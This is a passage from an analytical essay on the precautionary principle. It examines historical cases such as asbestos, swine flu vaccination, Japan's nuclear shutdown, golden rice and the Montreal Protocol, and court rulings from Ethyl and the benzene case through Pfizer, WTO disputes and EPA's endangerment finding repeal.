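A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added 20 more cases. Some, such as leaded petrol, were also clear false negatives. Others, such as those on mobile phones and nanotechnology, involved warnings that nobody had yet confirmed, so they can't show that regulators were wrong to wait.

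### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Asbestos is a cheap, fireproof mineral whose fibres cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg trace the warnings and the British government's response to them.

| Year | Warning | British response |
|---|---|---|
| **1898** | Factory inspector Lucy Deane reports lung injuries and describes the jagged fibres | None |
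| **1906** | A London doctor describes a patient who said nine workmates had died at about 30; a French inspector reports some 50 deaths | An inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease |
| **1930** | A survey finds asbestosis in 66 percent of workers with at least 20 years' service | Dust rules for parts of the industry in 1931, with two prosecutions by 1968 |
| **1955** | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-serving workers at one factory | Compensation for this cancer about 30 years later, and only for people who also have asbestosis |
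| **1960** | Doctors in South Africa trace 45 of 47 mesothelioma cases to asbestos, including people exposed as children on waste dumps | New dust rules in 1969, which take no account of cancer |
| **1986** | The World Health Organization's cancer agency concludes that all three main types cause cancer | A complete ban, adopted in 1998 and in force in 1999 |

The European Union adopted its own asbestos ban in 1999 and gave member states until 2005 to apply it. By then researchers expected past exposure to cause between 250,000 and 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years.

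The diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, which made it easy to be complacent. In 1906 the London doctor told the inquiry that factories now took more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely. People repeated this argument for most of the century. By the time anyone could measure the effect of one decade's dust, factories had become cleaner and the industry could again say that the danger was in the past. As late as the 1980s, workers themselves pointed to the healthy pensioners at the annual party, a group that excluded colleagues who had died of asbestosis. Deane had anticipated this in 1898. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has its survivors and that only mortality statistics would give convincing proof, but nobody collected those statistics.

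Deane's 1898 report was a good reason for Britain to extract asbestos dust and count the deaths, both of which were possible at the time, but it was not yet enough to justify a ban. Asbestos had real benefits. One writer claimed in 1919 that it could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s.

Much of the later delay had little to do with scientific uncertainty. The government accepted in 1931 that asbestos caused asbestosis, and by 1964 most experts accepted that it caused mesothelioma, so acting on that evidence would have been prevention rather than precaution. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided 34,000 of its 52,600 expected victims and 41 billion of the 67 billion guilders in expected costs. The figures come from a study for Greenpeace, a campaign group,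 and may be too high. They also measure the harm from ignoring good evidence, so they are weaker support for acting when the evidence is poor.

### The twelve lessons

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* draws general advice from its fourteen histories, mostly about how governments gather and use information. It advises officials to pay for long-term monitoring, look for gaps in what scientists study, listen to workers and local people, find out how people use a product in practice, and compare it with the alternatives. It also advises them to keep regulators independent of the industries they regulate.

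The editors suggest that regulators can prepare for ignorance too, by screening new chemicals for worrying properties without knowing what harm to expect. Nobody could have predicted everything that fluorocarbons or PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, would do. But chemists knew early on that these substances were new to nature, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere, so any problem would take decades to go away.

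The twelfth lesson, that officials should reduce potential harm once they have "reasonable grounds for concern", is more controversial. The histories can't show whether this is a good rule, because the editors started with disasters and worked backwards. Suppose regulators receive 1,000 equally credible warnings and 50 turn out to be right. Acting on all of them would prevent 50 disasters, but regulators would also be acting on 950 false alarms. If 500 were right, the rule would look much better, but a book about fourteen of the disasters would contain the same histories in both cases.

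The advice on monitoring doesn't have this problem, since monitoring also exposes false alarms. The editors acknowledge that their authors found the question about costs and benefits the hardest to answer, partly because most were technical experts rather than economists. The editors also accept, in the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions*, that some of the harm was impossible to foresee.

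### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill the gap on false positives with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases described as needless regulation and accepted four as false positives. The analysis first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

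They define a regulatory false positive as a case where a government took measures such as a ban, restriction or warning label against a suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They put high confidence at 67 percent or more.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones |
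| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No government regulated | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. But their four false positives out of 88 cases can't be read as an error rate, because the 88 include unsettled cases. Among only the real risks and the false positives, the share of false positives is 4 in 32, or one in eight. If half of the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, and governments had regulated them all, the share would be 20 in 64, or almost a third.

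The unsettled cases matter because the precautionary principle was written for them. When a regulator restricts a harmless product, its maker may stop selling it and stop paying for research, so nobody establishes that it was safe. Under the definition, many such mistakes would count as undecided.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the researchers were too quick to call a risk real. He says they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical links as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they publish the whole list so that others can try.

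The list is also a skewed sample, because most of the 88 cases come from a few books by authors who were looking for overreaction. They may have included weak examples, which would make genuine false alarms look rarer than they are. They are also likely to have missed products that never reached the market because of a mistaken fear.

### What the four false alarms cost

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one that caused the 1918-1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the entire country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus reappeared, which would have kept open the choice of whether to use it. Other officials thought it would then take too long to distribute the vaccine.

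The epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million in compensation.

In another of the four cases, American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize after the fungus of 1970, in case the disease came back as badly. Neither of these cases involved restricting a new technology, so only the other two closely resemble the usual disputes over precaution. The United States required warning labels on saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that most scientists now think doesn't apply to people. American regulators also approved no new uses of radiation to kill germs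 in food for almost twenty years, although later reviews found that irradiated food was safe.

Hansen and Tickner say that food irradiation had little impact on consumers because better hygiene could do the same job. But hygiene was not preventing all food poisoning, which cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year by one estimate they cite. They argue more convincingly that officials in 1977 couldn't have known the saccharin result was peculiar to rats. If so, it is only fair to make the same allowance for officials who permitted a dangerous product before anyone had reason to suspect it.

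### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Hansen and Tickner left out cases in which reducing one risk raises another, which may be the greatest harm precaution causes. Economists have tried to measure this harm in one case, Japan's nuclear shutdown. Before the 2011 accident at Fukushima, nuclear power supplied about 30 percent of Japan's electricity. Within 14 months every reactor had stopped, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. Utilities burned more fossil fuel instead and raised their prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions.

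Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared regions of Japan where electricity prices rose by different amounts. The increases differed because some utilities had relied on nuclear power much more than others, a reason unrelated to the health of local people. Where prices rose more, households used less electricity, and more people died during very cold weather. The researchers estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with roughly 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total would be about 4,600.

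For comparison, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation after the accident and projected another 130 from radiation. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident, though a revised abstract of their paper no longer says so. The evacuation, which accounted for almost all the deaths they attributed to the accident, was itself a precaution. It may have been justified, since more people might have received dangerous doses if they had stayed.

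The comparison also leaves out any accident the shutdown prevented. If about 50 reactors would otherwise have run for four years, the shutdown avoided 200 reactor-years of operation. At the historical rate of roughly one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, the chance of another meltdown in that time would have been about 5 percent. If that meltdown would have killed as many people as Fukushima did, the shutdown saved an average of 68 lives. For the average to reach 4,600, the meltdown would have had to kill more than 90,000 people. The benefit could have been larger if Japanese reactors were unusually vulnerable to earthquakes and tsunamis, or if the pause made them safer for decades afterwards. But the estimate of 4,600 deaths doesn't include those from the additional air pollution.

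The result depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster. For example, the government also urged people to save electricity, and that campaign may have caused some of the deaths. If the estimate is right, the government could have kept the reactors closed and still prevented many of the deaths by helping people pay for heating.

### Golden Rice

Estimates of the harm from delaying golden rice, the crop engineered to supply vitamin A, are much less certain. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade without it. They also calculated that the perceived dangers would have to amount to at least $199 million a year to explain the delay, assuming the government valued the option to wait. They interpret this figure, which is inferred from the delay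 and doesn't measure any actual danger, as a sign of the political power of the crop's opponents.

The total depends mainly on when farmers could have started planting. The original rice, announced in 2000, contained too little beta-carotene to make much difference, and scientists did not publish a much richer version until 2005. In the early 2010s, breeders were still reporting that the rice yielded less than the local varieties farmers preferred. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the crop in the Philippines, therefore attribute much of the delay to breeding rather than opposition. Each year in which the rice wasn't ready reduces Wesseler and Zilberman's figure by about 140,000 life-years, or a tenth.

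Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blames regulation for the slow breeding as well. Regulators assess each gene insertion separately, so breeders must choose one early and spend years testing it. When a chosen insertion harmed the plant's growth, the breeders had to switch to another. Looser rules would have let them try several at once, but it is hard to say how many years this would have saved.

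Other measures also reduced the number of people the rice could help. In the Philippines, the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008, while the government was handing out vitamin capsules. The rice could still have helped children the capsules missed. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024.

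### Asilomar and limits that scientists could relax

Early action can do much less harm if regulators begin with limits they can easily undo. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

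About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets and air locks. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The participants agreed to put off a few experiments.

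In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It then paid for a direct test, in which scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. The agency began to relax the rules within about three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

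The original fear now looks like a false alarm. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the episode as a mistake. But the pause lasted only months for most experiments, and research allowed under the strict rules produced the information that ended them. Asilomar is less useful as a model for technologies whose developers can't be trusted to hold back. Its participants were mainly academics who knew each other and depended on the same public funds, and they left out biological weapons and most ethical questions.

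### The Montreal Protocol

The dispute over spray cans ended differently, because the danger was worse than anyone had predicted. The United States banned fluorocarbons in most aerosols in the late 1970s, as did Canada, Norway and Sweden. Manufacturers elsewhere kept using them, and demand grew for other uses such as making foam. In May 1985 Farman and two colleagues reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica. Scientists had expected the first damage much higher in the atmosphere and over the tropics. The academy committee had estimated that a two-year delay would do little harm, but its estimate covered only the kind of loss that scientists could then calculate.

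Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main fluorocarbons by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, presents this as a decision made on insufficient evidence. Computer models had given contradictory forecasts, and instruments had not detected the predicted ozone losses over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Scientists did not prove that fluorocarbons caused the Antarctic ozone hole until March 1988.

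Farman disagrees in his chapter for the European Environment Agency. He points out that by 1987 satellites had confirmed the ozone hole, an expedition had found strong signs of a chemical cause, and the manufacturer Du Pont had accepted the need for some controls. He thinks the early aerosol bans were the only clear use of precaution in the ozone case. Both men have a stake, one in his treaty and the other in his discovery, but their facts are compatible. Governments in 1987 had seen serious damage and strongly suspected the cause but had not proved it, so the weak version of the precautionary principle was enough to justify the treaty.

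The negotiators also expected to revise the treaty. Panels of experts reviewed the science at regular intervals, and as the evidence grew, governments tightened the limits and extended the list of controlled substances from 8 to more than 90. At Asilomar, by contrast, learning led to looser rules. The treaty was unusually practical because 13 groups of companies made about three-quarters of the world's fluorocarbons and were willing to sell replacements if they had time to develop them. Farman complains that some of these replacements also damaged ozone, though less severely, while others were powerful greenhouse gases.

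According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Laboratories could relax the Asilomar rules within a few years, but nobody can quickly remove fluorocarbons from the atmosphere.

### Comparing Europe and the United States

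Some scholars concluded that the United States was more precautionary than Europe until the 1980s, and Europe more so afterwards. The United States acted earlier on aerosols, and during the 1970s it banned the hormone DES for fattening cattle, which Europe did only in 1987. In more recent disputes, Europe restricted hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops, which led to trade rulings against it. These disputes seem to support the common assumption that Europe is cautious and America is not.

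Anyone can support either view by choosing suitable examples. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues (2005) avoided this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004.

They found no significant average difference over the whole period. European regulation had become slightly stricter relative to American regulation since about 1990, but the most common pattern for an individual risk was no change. The famous disputes were not representative of the rest.

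Random sampling has drawbacks too. It gives a minor hazard the same weight as global warming. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on a percentage can also reach 10 points, so a modest difference could go unnoticed. Strictness is also an imperfect measure of precaution, because a government may wait for strong evidence and then regulate strictly.

Hammitt and his co-authors didn't study which regulations were mistakes, but researchers could adapt their method to do so. They could draw a random sample of warnings published in 1980, record how governments responded, and check what scientists later learned. Case histories can show how officials came to dismiss a warning, but estimating how often such warnings are right would require a sample of this kind. Without one, the claim that false negatives are more common than false positives is plausible but unproven.

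Even with an accurate count of both kinds of error, we wouldn't know which does more harm, because a few cases may account for most of it. The deaths from asbestos outweigh any number of needless labels on saccharin. But a mistaken precaution can also do great harm. If Wesseler and Zilberman are even half right, India lost 700,000 years of healthy life because golden rice was delayed.

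## Precautionary and risk-based regulation in statutes and courts

Officials who act on an early warning often have to defend the decision in court. Judges then decide whether the officials had enough evidence to act under a particular law, not whether the product is dangerous. To do this when the science is uncertain, they must settle who has to show what, and how convincingly. The leading cases don't fit neatly into lawyers' common description of American law as risk-based and European law as precautionary.

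### Lead in gasoline

American refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. By the mid-1970s about 90 percent of the country's gasoline contained lead, and cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the average lead content to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

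Everyone agreed that large doses of lead are poisonous, but scientists could not tell how much harm came from cars, because people also absorb lead from food and some children eat flakes of old paint. The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) gives other reasons why proof would be slow. Cars had emitted lead at the then-current rate for only 15 to 20 years, and the harm might take a lifetime to appear. Everybody breathed the lead, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and nobody could ethically dose volunteers with it.

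The lead companies argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. A three-judge panel set the rule aside, but the full court upheld it five to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that danger does not require actual harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm may be enough. EPA could rely on suspected links, trends and incomplete data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

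The companies also argued that lead from cars could be regulated only if it was dangerous by itself. Wright answered with the example of a person who got 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from air. That amount alone would pose no danger, but another 30 from food would bring the total to 60, a level at which symptoms may appear.

Wright's decision depended heavily on the Act's wording. To list a pollutant under a different section, EPA had to find an "adverse effect" on health, which Wright took to mean actual harm. Congress had therefore put both a precautionary rule and a non-precautionary one in the same statute. It had also required EPA to find that the likely substitute for an additive would not be equally dangerous before banning the additive outright. This requirement is close to the consistency test that Steel later proposed in response to Sunstein.

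A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded gasoline. This was much better evidence than EPA had in 1973, and scientists could collect it only because refiners were already removing the lead.

### Benzene

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene was known to cause leukemia at high doses, as in Turkish shoemakers who had breathed between 150 and 650 parts per million, but there was almost no evidence that it did so below 10. Dow Chemical had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would be expected, but the three had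 probably worked with other carcinogens.

OSHA's policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that the new limit would cost $266 million in equipment and about $200 million in first-year running costs, and would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. The cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber factories to $82,000 in refineries.

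Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. He wrote that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk, but the agency had left industry to prove that a safe level existed. A fifth justice, William Rehnquist, voted against the rule because he thought Congress had given OSHA too much power. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Thurgood Marshall wrote for the four dissenters that the law required no finding of significant risk.

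Stevens's test was less demanding than his critics suggest. He said it was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant. He also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

OSHA might even have won with the industry's own figures. An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000. Most of these workers breathed far less than the legal limit of 10 parts per million, so the risk at that limit was presumably higher, perhaps higher than one in a thousand. But OSHA had rejected the calculation, insisting that nobody could estimate the risk at low doses.

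### Why agencies began to calculate

EPA had found a "significant risk" from lead, so the two rulings have more in common than their outcomes suggest. They differ in how they treat a serious harm that is probably not real. Suppose scientists suspect two chemicals of killing workers:

| | Chance that it is harmful | Deaths per 1,000 workers if it is | Average deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chemical A** | 30% | 10 | 3 |
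| **Chemical B** | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

Under Wright's reasoning, the case for regulating A is stronger, because severity can make up for low probability. Read literally, Stevens's opinion would let OSHA regulate B but not A, because A is probably harmless. OSHA could avoid this result by including the doubt in its estimate and describing A as a risk of 3 in 1,000, or by cautiously assuming that A is harmful, but it would have to quantify the risk in either case.

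In *What Price Safety*, the political scientist Majone (2002) says the benzene case effectively obliged all American health regulators to use quantitative risk assessment. In most later disputes, companies argued about whether an agency's assessment was plausible, not whether the agency needed one. Officials could still be precautionary within an assessment by choosing the most cautious way to apply rat data to people. Majone objects that such caution has no natural stopping point, because a regulator can always pick a more sensitive species, or the most sensitive animal within it.

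The numbers took time to produce. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit described benzene's significant health risks as undisputed in *In re United Steelworkers of America*, yet OSHA had still not replaced the old limit. It returned to 1 part per million in 1987 with more data, according to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016). Workers waited nine years for a limit that OSHA had first issued in 1978. Whether OSHA or the court that ruled against it was more to blame is debatable, since OSHA could have begun a proper assessment the day it lost.

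Stevens had also said that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests below the exposure limit, to check whether the limit was right. This became important for cottonseed mills, where OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify a lower limit. According to a Justice Department brief, all the medical experts still wanted checks on workers who breathed the dust, partly to find out how dangerous it was. OSHA required the checks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them in 1987. An agency may thus need less evidence to require data collection than to restrict an activity.

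### The Pfizer judgment

Europe's leading case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Doctors feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it, and that this resistance would spread to people and make closely related medicines ineffective. Denmark banned it in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that the Danish evidence did not show an immediate risk, but that December the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics throughout the EU. Pfizer, the only manufacturer of virginiamycin, sued.

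In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the EU's ban on the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. It held that the authorities did not have to wait for conclusive proof or for people to fall ill, but they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They first had to get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. They could then disagree with their own experts, provided they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality to the experts' opinion.

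The Council met this standard by relying on parts of the committee's own report and on other expert studies. The judges were also deferential, checking complex scientific questions only for manifest error. A stricter court might have asked why the Council's judgment should prevail over that of its advisers.

The ban predates the six criteria that the European Commission published in 2000, but it shows what each of them involves in practice.

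| Criterion | What officials must do | The antibiotics ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Proportionality** | Fit the measure to the chosen level of protection; a total ban is sometimes the only adequate response | A total ban, but only on use as a growth promoter, which farmers could do without |
| **Non-discrimination** | Treat comparable cases alike and different cases differently | The Council banned four antibiotics related to human medicines and left four others on sale |
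| **Consistency** | Match measures already in place in similar areas where the data are complete | The EU had banned avoparcin, another growth promoter, for similar reasons in 1997, though the data there were incomplete too |
| **Costs and benefits** | Compare acting with not acting, including effects that have no price | The court held that public health could outweigh even heavy losses for the company |
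| **Review** | Re-examine the measure as the science develops | The Commission had to reconsider the ban by the end of 2000 |
| **Duty to supply evidence** | Say who must produce the missing data | The companies were expected to help monitor resistance in treated animals |

Proportionality, the first criterion, is the weakest constraint, because officials choose the level of protection and don't have to state it as a number. If they choose a very high level, almost any ban is proportional. Majone calls this "an adjustable peg". The last two criteria are harder to evade, since anyone can check whether a review took place.

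The EU went on to ban all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. By then, an international panel had reported to the World Health Organization on the effects of ending their use in Denmark. It found that resistant bacteria had become much less common in farm animals, although young pigs needed more treatment for diarrhea. Any benefit to human patients was harder to detect.

### Hormones and modified crops at the WTO

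Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may set stricter food safety rules than international standards recommend, but they must base them on a risk assessment. Under Article 5.7 of the relevant agreement, a government that lacks sufficient evidence may adopt a provisional measure while it looks for more, but it must review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

The first major test was the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. Majone recounts that in the 1980s the EU's own scientists concluded that the hormones would do no significant harm if farmers used them properly, and the Commission was willing to reconsider the ban. The European Parliament objected, and the Commission cancelled the scientists' remaining meetings. When the United States and Canada later complained to the WTO, the EU had no risk assessment that supported the ban. It argued that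 the ban was necessary to restore consumers' confidence and that precaution was a general principle of international law.

The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU in 1998. The EU's studies concerned hormones and cancer in general, not the residues in meat from treated cattle. The judges refused to count the "theoretical uncertainty" that remains because science can never prove a substance perfectly safe. They said precaution could not override the duty to assess the risk, and left open whether it was a principle of international law. But they held that an assessment need not be quantitative or show any minimum level of risk, and may rest on a respectable minority opinion. The EU could not use Article 5.7 because it had described its ban as permanent.

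The European market stayed closed after the ruling, and the United States and Canada imposed tariffs worth more than $100 million a year on European goods. The EU funded further research and in 2003 banned one hormone permanently and five others provisionally. A second appeal ended in 2008 without settling whether the new ban was legal, and the EU later agreed to import more beef from untreated cattle instead.

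In the dispute over genetically modified crops, a WTO panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its approval procedures. The EU had approved no new varieties between 1999 and 2003, although it never formally announced a moratorium. The panel also ruled against six member states that had banned crops the EU had already approved. They could not claim that the evidence was insufficient, because the EU's scientific committees had assessed the same crops and found no reason for a ban. The panel did not decide whether modified crops are safe. Its ruling means that a government may refuse a product, or restrict it temporarily while gathering evidence, but may not simply put off the decision.

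### Disguised protectionism

Majone thinks precaution is legitimate where damage may be serious and irreversible, but he argues that, as a general principle, it gives governments a respectable excuse for keeping out foreign goods. Besides hormones, he cites the EU's proposed limit on aflatoxin, a poison that mold produces in nuts and grain. World Bank economists estimated that the limit would cost African exporters $670 million and prevent 1.4 deaths per billion people each year. In an EU of about 375 million people, that was roughly one death every two years.

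He also accuses the Commission of a double standard. In the German Beer case of 1987, the European Court of Justice did not let Germany ban additives in beer without specific evidence that they were dangerous. Yet the Commission wanted the WTO to give the EU more freedom than the Court had given Germany, and interpreted Article 5.7 so that a "provisional" measure could last as long as the science remained incomplete.

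The Commission replies that its criteria are partly meant to prevent protectionism. Requiring non-discrimination and consistency should expose a rule that is strict only where foreigners are the main sellers. The hormones case is a better reply, because the Appellate Body ruled that the ban was not a disguised restriction on trade, citing in part Europeans' real anxiety about hormones. The ban also applied to European farmers. Pfizer, decided some months after Majone's article appeared, is a partial answer to the charge of a double standard. The court barred EU institutions from relying on hypothetical risks, much as Germany had been barred in the beer case.

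Neither reply addresses the aflatoxin case. Regulators can set a limit in good faith and apply it equally to everyone, yet still put nearly all its costs on foreigners who have no vote. A proper comparison of costs and benefits would show this, but the Commission's guidance refers to costs "to the Community", which leaves out African farmers.

### Sandeels

More recently, the EU has challenged a precautionary measure instead of defending one. In March 2024 the United Kingdom closed its part of the North Sea to fishing for sandeels, small oily fish that puffins, kittiwakes and other seabirds eat. The closure applied to all boats, but Danish boats had been taking most of the catch. The EU brought the first arbitration under its post-Brexit trade agreement with the UK, which commits both sides to a precautionary approach to fisheries. The EU argued that the science behind the closure was too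 weak, and that the closure was discriminatory and disproportionate.

The tribunal published its decision in May 2025. It accepted that the closure was based on the best available scientific advice, although the models linking fishing to seabird numbers were uncertain, and it rejected the charge of discrimination. But it found that ministers responsible for English waters had not properly weighed the cost to EU boats, which the UK had promised access until mid-2026. It upheld Scotland's closure because the Scottish government had weighed this cost better. The UK had to correct the fault but not reopen the fishery.

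At the EU's request, the tribunal enforced the Commission's own criterion of costs and benefits against the UK, which had acted on uncertain evidence. The ruling had little effect on the UK because the tribunal objected to how ministers had reached the decision rather than to the closure itself.

### "Sound science" as quality control or delay

Governments can also change the standard of proof for many agencies at once by defining what counts as good evidence. Demanding good evidence is reasonable, but the campaign for "sound science" has a bad reputation because the tobacco company Philip Morris secretly set up a group with that phrase in its name in the 1990s to oppose rules on secondhand smoke. Each rule about evidence should therefore be judged by its effects.

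The Data Quality Act of 2000, two paragraphs in a long spending bill, requires agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they publish and lets anyone affected ask them to correct it. In 2004 the Washington Post counted 39 petitions with potentially broad effects, 32 of them filed by businesses and their lobbyists. One concerned atrazine, a common weedkiller that some studies had linked to hormonal changes in frogs. The petitioners argued that EPA couldn't rely on such findings until it had an officially validated test for hormonal effects. No such test existed, so accepting this argument meant delaying regulation. EPA then declined, for the time being, to regulate atrazine on the basis of hormonal effects.

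Environmentalists have also used the Act. In 2005, after they filed a petition about the Florida panther, the Fish and Wildlife Service admitted that it had used faulty data on the animal's habitat. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the Act gives people no right to sue when their petitions are denied, which limits how long a company can use the Act to delay an agency.

President Donald Trump's May 2025 executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science" requires federal science to be reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, and subject to unbiased peer review, among other things. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential findings where they legally can. Few scientists would object to these aims, but thousands signed a letter against the order, mainly because it puts political appointees in charge of correcting scientific information and disciplining those who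 break the rules.

The order also tells agencies not to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires it or they are relevant to the decision. Its examples include the RCP8.5 climate scenario, which assumes implausible growth in coal use, and a government forecast of how many right whales would die in lobster gear. Officials had used pessimistic assumptions in that forecast to give the whales the benefit of the doubt, but in 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Endangered Species Act called for the likely outcome instead. These criticisms are fair, but the order contains no matching warning against overly optimistic assumptions, so it guards against false positives more than false negatives.

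The two uses differ in whether officials can act while the doubt remains. They can if they only have to publish the margin of error, but not if they must first eliminate the doubt, as with atrazine.

### Repealing the endangerment finding

The biggest current dispute of this kind is over EPA's 2009 endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that the statute requires EPA to regulate pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" people. Congress adopted this wording, which is more precautionary than "will endanger", in 1977, the year after the lead ruling.

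EPA had earlier cited scientific uncertainty as a reason not to decide. The Supreme Court rejected that reason in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that EPA could decline to make a finding only if the uncertainty was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", and that EPA would have to say so. EPA made the finding in 2009, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012, ruling that some remaining uncertainty was not enough to overturn it.

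In July 2025 EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding (Baker Botts, *9 Questions About EPA’s Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*). The agency reconsidered the science, relying on a draft report by five researchers who thought other scientists had overstated the danger of warming. In September the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute. A federal court later found that the government had broken transparency law in how it used the five researchers.

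By the time EPA completed the repeal on February 12, 2026, it had largely stopped arguing that the science was uncertain. The final rule "didn't attack science" (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026, *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*) but relied on legal arguments about what the Clean Air Act covers. EPA also argued that American vehicles emit too little for regulation to make a difference (examined in Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). In 2009 the agency had estimated that these vehicles produced about 4 percent of world emissions. The lead companies made a similar argument in 1976, when they said their product had to be dangerous by itself to be regulated. Wright compared this to measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill. EPA can reply that American cars produced most of the lead in American air, so removing it was bound to help.

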